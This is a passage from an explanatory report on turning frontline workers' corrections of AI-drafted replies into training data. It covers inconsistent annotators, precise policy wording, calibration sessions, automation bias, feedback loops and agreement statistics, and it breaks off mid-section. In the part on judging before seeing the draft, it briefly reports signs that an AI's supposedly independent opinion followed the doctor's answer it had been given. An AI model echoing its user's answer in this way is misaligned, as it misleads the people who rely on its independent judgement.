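| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps a weak one | Use it for training |

To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as genuine. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Because the researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in general. Across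 all 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items in that dataset, about 20% had scores at least 15 points apart.

In a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators had rated content about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias and not just random noise. They answer the objection that the annotators weren't paying attention by noting that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings could be mechanical, though, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to contradict themselves. They leave open whether filtering people this way would produce a better model.

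Neither objection defeats the case for one refund rule. Workers don't need a personal opinion on whether 33 is more than 30, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The objections matter more for questions the standard leaves open, such as whether a reply should begin with an apology. The standard can sensibly set one rule for what the customer is owed, because unequal treatment there does harm, and accept several answers on tone and layout. Workers comparing two drafts then need a way to record that both are fine, or that they have no view.

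A rule that all sites share can still be wrong. If most workers at all three sites think customers in the neighbour's situation deserve a refund, the company should record that opinion even while it requires store credit. Workers should still follow the rule when they correct the system, and their objections should go to whoever can change it.

### Writing a rule that people apply alike

Chakrabarti and colleagues built CoPE, a small language model that labels posts under whatever written policy a user supplies. They trained it on policies that contradict each other, so that the same post broke one policy and complied with another. The model had to follow the text, because a general sense of what looks offensive would often give the wrong label. This works only if each policy leads to one answer, so the researchers needed a reliable way to write such policies. Frontline workers also need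 rules that lead to one answer, because they will fall back on local habit if a rule is vague.

Every policy in the project has four parts: a definition, a list of what breaks the policy, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. Each policy leads to a yes or no answer. The researchers left out anything a reader could not check from the post itself, such as what the poster intended or whether a claim was true. They contrast a vague rule, "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", with one that bans calls for violence, defines violence and lists the groups.

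To find unclear wording, they drafted a policy by hand and had a language model rewrite it in different words with the same meaning. Another AI system then labelled a set of posts under both versions. People looked only at the posts that received different labels, worked out which words had caused the difference and revised the draft. They repeated this until the two sets of labels reached an F1 above 0.9. (F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and misses.)

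The same test would have exposed the problem with the refund rule. One natural rewording of "within 30 days of delivery" is "within 30 days of receiving the item". The customer whose neighbour held the parcel is on day 26 under the new wording and gets a refund, but may be on day 33 under the original, which is past the limit.

The original rule has other gaps. "Unused" might or might not cover an opened box, a support agent can't see the kettle anyway, and the final clause doesn't make clear what the customer gets if the item arrived faulty. A version in the CoPE format might read:

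> Delivery is the date on which the courier's tracking record marks the parcel as delivered, and day 1 is the day after. If there is no tracking record, ask the customer for the delivery date before deciding. If the courier took the parcel to the wrong address, count from the day the customer received it. Delivery to a neighbour who accepts the parcel for the customer does not count as a wrong address. Refund in full if the item arrived faulty, whatever the date, or if the customer first asks on or before day 30 and reports that the item is unused. Opening the box does not count as use. In all other cases, offer store credit. How long someone has been a customer makes no difference. For example, a customer who opened the box but never filled the kettle and asks on day 12 gets a full refund. A customer whose neighbour held the parcel for a week and who asks on day 33 gets store credit, as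 does a customer of ten years who asks on day 40 about an item with no fault.

The written standard becomes much longer than the original, and it will keep growing. *Dietary assessment of British police force employees* (Gibson, Eriksen and colleagues, 2017) describes a project in which coders matched handwritten food diaries to a database of foods. Flow diagrams guided the ordinary decisions, and a codebook of more than 600 entries covered foods with no exact match. Every two months, dietitians and nutritionists checked a random 5% of the coded diaries, and recurring errors led to new codebook entries or diagrams. Over the first ten checks, the average error rate was 3.7% per diary. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of that is due to the codebook. A low average can also hide serious mistakes. When the team screened for implausible quantities, it found gross errors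 in 12% of diaries, such as 260 grams of coffee powder entered instead of 260 grams of made coffee.

All new entries should go into one document. If workers also get rulings by email, in chat and from team leaders, they can end up with conflicting guidance, as Facebook's moderators did.

Exact wording also has limits. On the researchers' own test sets, CoPE achieved an F1 of 0.88 to 0.91 for hate speech, toxic speech, sexual content and self-harm, but only 0.73 for harassment. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether inconsistent data or the subject itself caused the lower score. Their rewording test also compares one AI system's labels under two wordings, so it can miss a gap that both wordings share. For example, the new refund rule doesn't mention collection lockers, and a faithful paraphrase wouldn't either. People have to try the rule on real cases to find such gaps.

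### A calibration session, step by step

In a calibration session, people judge the same cases separately and then meet to reconcile how they interpret the standard. Call centres use these sessions for the staff who score agents' calls. *Call Calibration* (Beres, 2012), an archived page of US government guidance, recommends at least an hour per session, with five or six recorded calls that participants receive beforehand. Klein's *Inter-Rater Reliability Training Exercises for CATI Supervisors* describes similar exercises for the 15 people who rate telephone interviewers at the University of Wisconsin Survey Center. Workers who correct AI drafts could follow the same steps.

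*Choosing cases.* ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, guidance from a large American testing organisation, recommends examples that cover every score level and many kinds of answer, including odd ones. Several experts should agree on the right score for each. The refund company might choose two reference cases, whose answers experts have already agreed on, to test the group's accuracy, and four cases that workers have disputed, to help find gaps in the rule. Cases should come from every site, or the group will discuss only the problems that workers at one site notice.

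Six workers, two from each site, receive the cases a few days ahead and score them alone. For each case, they write down what they would send and which words of the standard they relied on. In one case, a customer wants a refund on an unused toaster that the courier put in a collection locker 32 days ago and the customer picked up 29 days ago.

*Revealing the answers.* The facilitator shows everybody's answers at once. For example, four people might refund the toaster and two might offer store credit. For call scores, *Call Calibration* suggests first aiming to get everyone within five points, or 10%, of each other, then tightening that target in later sessions. It warns that a team may need many sessions to reach even the first target.

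A target like this is harder for a large group to meet, because it depends on the highest and lowest scores. If individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between the highest and lowest averages about 3.4 points among three people and 6.9 among fifteen. Totals can also agree by accident, for example if two reviewers deduct the same number of points for different faults. For refund decisions, it is simpler to count the cases where everyone chose the same outcome.

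*Discussing reasons.* *Call Calibration* has one person summarise the call and explain where they took off points. Participants take turns in this role so that everyone learns it. The others then explain their own scores. The facilitator takes notes and keeps the discussion on things people can observe. One ground rule is not to make a decision just because everyone is tired of the discussion. In the toaster case, the two people who chose store credit explain that the tracking record marked the parcel as delivered when it reached the locker. The other four had assumed that a locker is like a courier's depot.

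*Adjudicating.* According to *Call Calibration*, it isn't important for everyone to agree on a final score, as long as they all understand the criteria. That may be enough for coaching call-centre staff, but an AI system learns from the decisions themselves, so someone has to settle disagreements, and the company should name that person in advance. Here the head of refunds decides that locker parcels count from the day of collection, and records as the reason that the tracking record also shows that date.

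The facilitator adds the locker rule to the standard's list of exceptions, gives the standard a new version number and sends it to every site. *Call Calibration* recommends sending notes to everyone who took part, but the workers who didn't take part need them more.

*Scoring fresh cases.* Finally, the six workers judge a new set of cases alone, including some with lockers and some with parcels held at a post office. Repeating the old cases would mostly test their memory. If they still disagree about lockers, the new wording has failed. Klein describes a three-month cycle that also tests raters on new cases. They score a benchmark interview independently, discuss another as a group, rate live interviews in pairs and then score a second benchmark.

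According to Klein, the group part of that cycle has two drawbacks. One exercise takes several hours, so the group covers only one interview in depth, and group dynamics stop some people from taking part. Working in pairs exposes raters to a wider range of interviews, but it takes more time and money, and two people can come to agree with each other without agreeing with the other raters.

### Deference to senior people

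*Call Calibration* recommends involving senior managers so that they see how staff apply the standards, and also says people should be able to share opinions without fear of retribution. These aims can conflict. If the head of refunds speaks first in the session, a written split of four to two can turn into six spoken votes for the boss's answer. The notes would then show perfect agreement, and nobody would notice the gap in the rule.

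Scoring alone before the discussion helps because each person commits to an answer without hearing anyone else's. Koshy and colleagues' prototype for panel votes does this in software by hiding others' votes from a moderator until that moderator has voted. But people can still change their answers to please a manager once the discussion starts, or guess the manager's answer in advance, especially if their own quality scores depend on matching it.

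The company can limit this by having the adjudicator speak last and by measuring agreement only from the answers workers wrote before the discussion. Answers given afterward reflect both understanding and deference. The fresh cases help distinguish the two, provided that workers judge them alone and the manager hasn't already hinted at the answers.

### What trials of rater training found

There is little evidence from call centres. *Call Calibration* says calibration brings large rewards but gives no figures, and Klein reports that supervisors liked the new cycle but does not report a fall in errors. The controlled trials come from staff appraisal and exam marking.

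*Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014) reviews earlier studies that compared two kinds of training. Rater error training warns people against suspicious patterns, such as giving too many high scores. Frame-of-reference training teaches the scoring guide through examples scored by experts, followed by practice.

In two studies, error training, which warns raters about patterns in their ratings, made them less accurate. Bernardin and Pence (1980) gave it to one group of students before they rated their instructors, and that group was less accurate than students with no training. Pulakos (1984) randomly assigned 108 students to frame-of-reference training, error training, both or neither. Students who had only frame-of-reference training were the most accurate, and those who had only error training were the least accurate.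 Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) combined 29 studies and found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. So telling the workers at Site C that they approve too many refunds could well backfire, because they might refuse more requests without getting better at choosing which ones to refuse.

Raczynski's own trial tested whether people need to learn as a group. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced raters of school essays to one of two versions of frame-of-reference training, and 62 finished. Both versions used the same scored examples and explanations. In the self-paced version, raters worked alone and met a trainer twice. In the collaborative version, they also discussed the examples as a group. All then scored the same 50 essays on a five-point scale, and Raczynski counted a score as accurate if it exactly matched the experts'.

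Both groups scored the quality of ideas, one of four aspects rated, accurately about 71% of the time (p = 0.93). The trial makes a large advantage for group discussion unlikely, but it was too small to establish Raczynski's conclusion that the cheaper self-paced method was equally effective. It had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small difference. It also had no untrained group, so it does not show how much either method improved accuracy.

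Raters' accuracy depended more on the essay than on how they were trained. Four experts had scored each essay independently, and Raczynski used only essays on which at least three agreed. When all four agreed on the score for ideas, raters matched it about 79% of the time. When one expert dissented, they matched it about 63% of the time, and the pattern was nearly the same for both groups. Cases that divide experts are therefore likely to divide workers too, however the company trains them. For these cases, a clearer rule may help more than another training session.

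For a feedback programme, these results suggest using group sessions mainly to find gaps in the standard. A few people from each site are enough for that. Everyone else can work alone through cases with explained answers, which is also easier to fit around serving customers.

Training also leaves some differences in place. Weigle (1998), another study in Raczynski's review, tested 16 essay raters before and after group training. They became more consistent with themselves but still differed in how harshly they scored. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated how well people handled conflict and managed projects in group conversations. Their agreement was only moderate, even after the team had refined the parts of the scoring guide that raters found ambiguous and held several rounds of calibration. Kappa ranged from 0.45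 to 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Refund requests are easier to judge than teamwork, but workers asked to rate "empathy" could still disagree after similar training.

Feedback during the work might prevent drift, but one attempt to test this failed. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, studied raters of essays for the Golden State Examination, a test for Californian school students. They estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods and gave feedback to the table leaders, who passed it on to the raters. Severity drifted towards the mean, so raters became more alike, though not necessarily more accurate. The researchers blamed contamination among the table leaders for the failure of the planned comparison between feedback and no feedback. Presumably, leaders used what they had learned about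 their raters' marking even in periods or groups meant to go without feedback. A company that wants to test feedback should therefore assign whole sites to receive it or not, because what a manager learns from feedback will reach all of that manager's workers.

### Entry tests for new workers

New workers can correct drafts from their first day, but their corrections should stay out of the training data until they show they can apply the standard. In the food-diary project, each new coder first coded ten test diaries. A dietitian or nutritionist checked every diary and gave the coder individual feedback after each one. Coders with an error rate above 10% per diary had to code more test diaries until the rate came down.

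Ten diaries are a reasonable test because each covers a week of meals and so contains many separate decisions. Ten refund requests are a weaker test because each contains only one. If the pass mark is nine out of ten, a worker who is right 95% of the time has a 91% chance of passing, but a worker who is right only 80% of the time still has a 38% chance. With 50 requests and a pass mark of 45, those chances are 96% and 5%.

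The mix of cases matters as much as their number. If the AI system's drafts are right 90% of the time and the test uses ordinary drafts, a worker who accepts everything without reading it scores 90%. About half the drafts in a test should therefore be wrong, and the company should report accuracy separately for right and wrong drafts, which also exposes workers who change everything. The test needs borderline cases too, since nearly everyone will get the clear ones right.

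Workers can keep learning after the test. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) reports two experiments in which newly trained raters received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored. The feedback made them more accurate than raters who received none. A structured form listing a response's strengths and weaknesses worked at least as well as a written explanation of the score.

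To keep the cost down, Attali based the feedback on scores and explanations that other raters had produced in their normal work. That would be risky at the refund company, because new workers at Site C would learn the site's habit from colleagues who approve 90% of borderline refunds. Using reference cases avoids this, but experts have to settle the answers first.

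## Collecting corrections during live work

Once workers can apply the standard, the company has to record their corrections while customers wait for replies. Airbnb's pilot shows that support agents can provide these corrections alongside their normal work. A harder problem is that workers usually see the AI's draft before forming their own judgment, and the draft influences it.

### The Airbnb pilot

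Before the pilot, Airbnb collected annotations offline, using spreadsheets and a labelling tool to go through past and simulated cases. Updating its models this way took three months. In the pilot, Zhao and colleagues gave 40 agents a form to fill in while they served customers in the US, on a messaging channel that allowed hours for a reply. Each agent annotated about 11 cases a day, and together they annotated more than 5,000. At that pace, 40 agents would finish in about 12 working days, so the pilot can't show much about fatigue or drift.

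The form has four steps. The agent compares two drafts, shown in random order, and marks which is better and by how much. They then record whether they will use the draft and explain why in their own words, rate the relevance of the documents the model used, and note any missing knowledge. In a later test, the median times for these steps added up to nearly six minutes a case, or about an hour a day. Some cases took far longer, and the averages add up to ten minutes even without the extremes. Zhao and colleagues still report that the agents were about as productive as agents who did no annotation. They may have filled in the form during gaps in slow messaging, which agents on live chat wouldn't have.

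A language model checks the annotations against the agent's reply to the customer, and people check a sample. Software then discards annotations with low review scores or weak preferences. Engineers retrain the search, ranking and drafting models on the remaining annotations, test them and redeploy them, a cycle that now takes weeks. They mix old annotations with new ones because the mix gave better document rankings than new ones alone, even on recent cases. Reusing old annotations is safe only while the rules behind them still apply.

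The retrained models improved on every measure:

| Measure | Before the pilot | Trained on offline annotations | Trained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between sources cited by the model and by people | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
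| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

When people compared whole replies, they preferred the retrained system's 60% of the time and the old system's 33%. Agents also adopted the retrained system's drafts 4.5% more often.

The comparison with offline training favours the live annotations, because the test cases were the most recent 10% of those same annotations. If the agents shared a habit, it would appear in both the training data and the test, and a model that learned it would score higher. The gains also depended on the model. Helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion. Companies that start with today's much stronger models may gain less.

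Zhao and colleagues also trained the models with and without the language-model filter. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for search and ranking, and 34.5% of those for drafting. With it, the share of relevant documents found rose from 0.670 to 0.708 and citation overlap from 0.112 to 0.131, while the other measures barely changed. Without it, the figures for these two measures were identical to those for offline annotations, so the filter may explain the whole advantage of live annotation on both.

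Another test compared ways of choosing training examples for the drafting model. Training on clear preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation overlap from 0.123 to 0.109. When the engineers kept only preferred drafts that agents had also adopted, citation overlap rose to 0.137 and helpfulness fell to 0.718. This is probably because agents may prefer a draft that reads well, but they have to answer for the facts in a reply they send.

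### Consistent with whom?

Zhao and colleagues measure annotation quality with an "agreement score". Live annotation scored higher than offline annotation on preference (0.832 against 0.635), adoption (0.775 against 0.721) and document relevance (0.923 against 0.436). Missing knowledge has no offline score because the offline tool could not capture it properly.

Reviewers looked for contradictions between an agent's annotations and the reply the same agent sent, so these scores do not show that agents agree with one another. Suppose the worker at Site A prefers a full refund for the neighbour request and sends it, while the worker at Site B prefers store credit and sends that. Both would score perfectly despite making different decisions. The filter would also keep both workers' annotations, since it looks for the same kind of contradiction.

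The score is still useful for catching careless form-filling. But it favors live annotation, because agents who have just answered a customer know what they did and why, while offline annotators may never have handled the cases they annotate.

A second experiment, on about 2,000 cases, compared annotating during the conversation with annotating after it. For missing knowledge, the score was 76.5% when agents recorded it during the conversation and 63.9% when they recorded it afterward. Timing made almost no difference to the other three steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording missing knowledge immediately if the customer can wait, and leaving the rest until after the reply.

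The advice is sensible, since people soon forget which page they looked up, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each score averages the verdicts of a language model and human reviewers. Waiting lowered the language model's score by 18.5 points and the reviewers' score by only 6.5. Zhao and colleagues justify the averaging by citing a correlation above 0.90 between the two. The eight pairs of average scores they publish correlate at about that level, but this doesn't show that the language model and the reviewers flag the same cases.

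The preference step also scored only about 67% in this experiment, whichever timing the agents used. That is much closer to the earlier offline score than to the live one, and the paper does not explain why.

### How the draft shapes the correction

Adoption is a good filter only if agents check the drafts they adopt. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors or potentially harmful omissions, and doctors sent 35–45% of these unedited. According to Medical Economics, all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

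Psychologists describe two tendencies that could produce this result. In anchoring, people stay close to the first answer they see, whatever its source. In automation bias, they favour a suggestion because it comes from an automated system.

Expertise gives only partial protection. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

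| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the gaps reflect both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how many errors they would let through in routine work.

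An AI system can also mislead people by leaving something out. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent. This makes Airbnb's missing-knowledge step both valuable and difficult. An agent who reads a fluent reply about refunds may not think to ask whether it should have mentioned the courier's tracking record.

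People are also much better at catching typing errors than mistakes in applying a rule. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the written definitions. For one table, the AI's answer was right, but participants had to know the rules to recognise this, and only 21% accepted it. The participants were crowdworkers who had been given a brief tutorial, so trained staff should do better. Still, corrections are probably least reliable when they depend on how to apply a rule, which is where a company most needs them.

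Participants sceptical of AI made fewer mistakes overall, but they also changed more correct answers. Early errors by the AI did not make people noticeably more careful later. Training may not be enough either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given faulty advice still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

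Evidence from health care suggests that workers do not copy AI output wholesale. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health workers in New York used only 19.4% of AI drafts. In the live trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. *For the record* also cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But workers who ignore most drafts can still miss errors in the ones they use, and those replies are logged as accepted.

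### Trials of AI-assisted clinical coding

Clinical coding has a written standard, so it should be a good setting for measuring whether AI suggestions make people more accurate. The trials so far have measured speed better than accuracy.

Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested a tool that suggests five to seven diagnosis codes for a hospital discharge summary. Fifteen coders from Norway and Sweden each coded ten long summaries and ten short ones. One group coded the long summaries unaided and the short ones with the tool, and the other group did the reverse. The median time for long summaries was about 122 seconds with the tool and 270 without it, but the times for short summaries did not differ significantly. Accuracy for long summaries was 67% with the tool and 62% without it, and for short ones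 70% and 60%, but with only 300 coded summaries these differences could be due to chance.

Language may explain part of the time saving. The summaries were in Swedish, and six of the nine people who coded the long ones without the tool were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who coded them with it. If the mostly Norwegian group read Swedish more slowly, the tool would look better than it was on long summaries and worse on short ones, which matches the results.

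*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, run during normal work at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Over 13 weeks, ten certified coders handled 10,688 summaries. A weekly rota assigned each coder to work manually or with one of three AI models, until a national change of coding version cut the schedule short. On average, coders were faster with each model than without one.

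The AI-assisted share of summaries rose from 37% in October to 91% in December, so most of the manual work probably dates from the first month. Practice or a change in workload could therefore explain some of the saving, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the rota does not rule out such effects.

They also say that accuracy held up, but the main article does not give the coders' accuracy with and without AI. It reports how closely the models' codes matched the coders' final codes. Coders had chosen many of those codes while seeing a model's suggestions, so a match could mean that the model was right or that the coder followed its suggestion.

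Chomutare and colleagues cite an earlier Taiwanese study with the opposite result to their own, in which coders became significantly more accurate with AI suggestions but saved little time. None of these trials reports accuracy separately for cases where the suggestions were wrong. A company deciding whether to train on its coders' corrections needs that figure most, because average accuracy can improve while coders accept more of the AI's mistakes.

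### When accepted drafts become training data

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much a model's suggestions can shift human labels towards its own. Crowdworkers assigned themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, to 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept labels that at least three had chosen. GPT-4's suggestions had an F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the suggestions. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in the labels for 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

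The suggestions also made the annotators appear to agree more. All five endorsed only 8% of GPT-4's labels when working unaided, but 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. The task was subjective and the annotators were not experts, so support agents with a clear rule may be harder to sway. But if engineers trained a model on labels that people had chosen with its help, they would largely be training it to repeat its own suggestions, and they would be taking the high agreement as proof of quality.

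The same can happen with refunds. Suppose the assistant always offers store credit for a certain type of request, where 80% of workers deciding unaided would correctly give a refund. Half of the workers send whatever draft they see, and the other half decide for themselves. The share of refunds in the log is then

0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 80% = 40%

Fine-tuning on the replies roughly copies that rate, so the next version of the assistant offers refunds 40% of the time. The share in the next log is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%, and the share in the one after that is 70%. The assistant needs several rounds of training to get close to the right rate.

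If the company instead treats every reply as a preference and uses a method that exaggerates the majority, the assistant may never improve. Only 40% of the replies in the log offer refunds, so the next version still offers store credit almost every time, and the next log looks the same. This happens whenever workers send more than half of the wrong drafts unchanged. That threshold is not far above the 35–45% in the doctors' simulation.

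More data from the same workflow would not help, because the errors are all biased towards the draft. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found errors were more systematic when people corrected machine suggestions and more random when they worked unaided. The company could leave unedited drafts out of training, but it would then learn only from cases where somebody objected and lose its evidence of what the assistant does well.

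### Interface choices and what they cost

A company can limit these effects through the design of the correction screen, though most of the options cost workers' time.

Agents can record corrections during a conversation or afterwards. At Airbnb, the missing-knowledge step took agents a median of 1.6 minutes, which is acceptable in email but long in a live chat. For chat, a one-click flag during the conversation and a fuller note afterwards may be a reasonable compromise. Agents can complete the other steps later with little loss of accuracy, provided they have time set aside to do so.

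Requiring workers to give reasons for their decisions helps a reviewer tell whether they were interpreting the rule or wanted to close the case. But if workers must give a reason only when they change a draft, accepting it becomes easier than correcting it. Beck and colleagues tested a similar burden by requiring half of their participants to enter the right value whenever they marked the AI's answer as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's errors, but they also changed fewer correct answers. Their overall accuracy was therefore no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others.

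Wrongly accepting a draft harms a feedback programme more than wrongly correcting one, because an accepted error reinforces what the model already does. The fairer design is to ask workers for a reason on a random sample of all cases, including accepted drafts, and to let them click on the clause they relied on instead of writing an explanation. This takes time even when the draft was correct, which will be hardest on workers who face quotas.

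Without a "cannot tell" button, a worker who doesn't know when the parcel arrived has to guess, and the log records the guess as a judgement. The button should be separate from "both drafts are fine", because "cannot tell" means information is missing, while "both drafts are fine" means the question has several good answers. Workers may use "cannot tell" to skip difficult cases, however, leaving mostly easy ones for training. Zhao and colleagues suggest making feedback optional, with "skip" as the default, and using statistical weighting to correct for who answers. A company could also send a sample of the skipped cases to a reviewer.

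*Random draft order.* If 10% of workers always choose the draft on the left, and the newer model's draft always appears there, those workers add a steady bias in its favour. If the order is random, they choose each model's draft about equally often, and their choices become noise that averages out with more data. Randomising takes almost no effort, but it can't help when both drafts make the same mistake or when the worker sees only one.

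*How strongly the screen presents the suggestion.* Schroeder and colleagues' annotators spent about 66 seconds on each excerpt when the screen highlighted suggested labels and 78 when it listed them as text. Annotators without suggestions took only 54 seconds, partly because they had none to rate. Highlighting was faster than the list, but annotators who saw highlights also accepted the model's labels most unanimously. Filling in the refund decision in advance would probably have a similar effect.

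The most direct way to find out what workers think without the AI's influence is to have them read the request and record a decision before seeing the AI's draft, in a small random share of cases. If workers choose refunds in 80% of these cases but in only 40% of similar cases where they see the draft first, the 40-point difference measures how much the draft sways them.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in a trial with 70 doctors (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025). Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who judged first and then revised their answers scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But seeing the AI first gave a significantly better score on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. Among participants who followed the instructions, judging first took about 92 seconds (15%) longer per case. If workers at the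 refund company judged first on 5% of cases and also took 15% longer on each, total handling time would rise by less than 1%. Writing a reply from scratch would take much longer, so the worker should record only the decision, such as refund or store credit.

In that trial, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to judge first did not always follow the procedure, so the software should hide the draft until the worker has answered. The researchers also saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent opinion followed the doctor's answer, which it had received with the case. The assistant should therefore write its draft before it receives the worker's decision.

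At Airbnb's pace of about 440 cases a day, a 5% sample would produce 22 such decisions a day and 400 in under four weeks. Those 400 would be enough to estimate a company-wide refund rate to within about 5 percentage points, but comparing three sites would take longer.

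## Measuring agreement and accuracy

Workers who decide before they see the AI's draft can still disagree with each other, or all misapply the rule in the same way. To detect either problem, a company needs more than one person to judge some of the cases. Comparing the independent judgments of two frontline workers on the same cases shows how often they agree. Comparing a worker's judgments with an expert's comes closer to measuring accuracy, provided the expert is right.

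### Choosing the cases to judge twice

Overlap cases, which two or more workers judge independently, should be a random sample of everything workers handled, including drafts they sent unchanged. A company that rechecks only edited drafts will miss the errors in drafts that nobody edited. The second worker should usually come from a different site, since colleagues at one site may share a habit.

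A random sample contains few rare cases, so the company also needs a separate sample of rare or difficult ones. McKenzie, Scott and colleagues (2011), in *Reliability of Routinely Collected Hospital Data for Child Maltreatment Surveillance*, studied how hospitals in Queensland, Australia, coded child abuse and neglect. Only 0.3% of children's hospital stays in Australia had such a code, so 923 random records would have included about three. The researchers instead drew separate samples of records with a definite maltreatment code, records with a possible one and records with an ordinary injury code. The refund company could do the same for requests made around day 30 or those with a disputed delivery date. It should report the results from this sample separately, because workers will disagree more often on hard cases.

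The second judge must not see the first judgment before deciding, because it could influence them. In the Queensland study, an auditor recoded each record before seeing the original codes. For the same reason, the company should hide the AI's draft from both workers in at least some overlap cases. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, suggest measuring the influence of earlier reviews by showing them to one group of reviewers and hiding them from another. A company that can't run this experiment can compare how reviewers' judgments change after their procedure changes with how judgments change over the same period among reviewers whose procedure stays the same.

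Teams should report results for each rule, because an overall score can hide a problem with one of them. Yang and colleagues at Google illustrate this with synthetic data in which three reviewers answer a set of questions about 1,528 products. The overall kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.48, but the scores for four individual questions were 0.65, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.09, so the last question needs rewriting.

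The company should also compare agreement within sites and between them. Suppose, as before, that workers at Site C approve 90% of borderline refunds and workers at the other two sites approve 30%, and that each worker decides independently. Two workers at Site C would agree on 82% of requests, two workers from the other sites on 58%, and one worker from each group on only 34%. Site C has the highest internal agreement, but if the standard allows a refund in 40% of these requests, and workers' decisions are unrelated to whether the standard allows the refund, Site C's workers are right 42% of the time and workers at the other sites 54%.

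### Four agreement statistics

Suppose two workers check the same 1,000 AI drafts and mark each one "fine" or "wrong". Both say "fine" on 920 and "wrong" on 20. They disagree on the other 60, of which each worker marks 30 "wrong".

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases on which two workers give the same answer. If they agree on 940 out of 1,000 cases, it is 94%. This measure is easy to understand but misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two workers who each marked a random 5% of drafts as wrong, without reading any, would still agree about 90.5% of the time.

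*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this. Its formula, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives in a guide to agreement statistics, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each worker uses each answer. In the example, each worker says "fine" 95% of the time and "wrong" 5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is 0.035 / 0.095 = 0.37.

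*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement, 0.06, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the answers were paired at random, about 0.095. Alpha is also 0.37. It is often more practical than kappa for live work because it can handle any number of workers, even when some of them did not judge every case. It can also give small differences between answers less weight than large ones, though somebody has to decide how much less, and that choice affects the score.

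*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible answers, the estimate is

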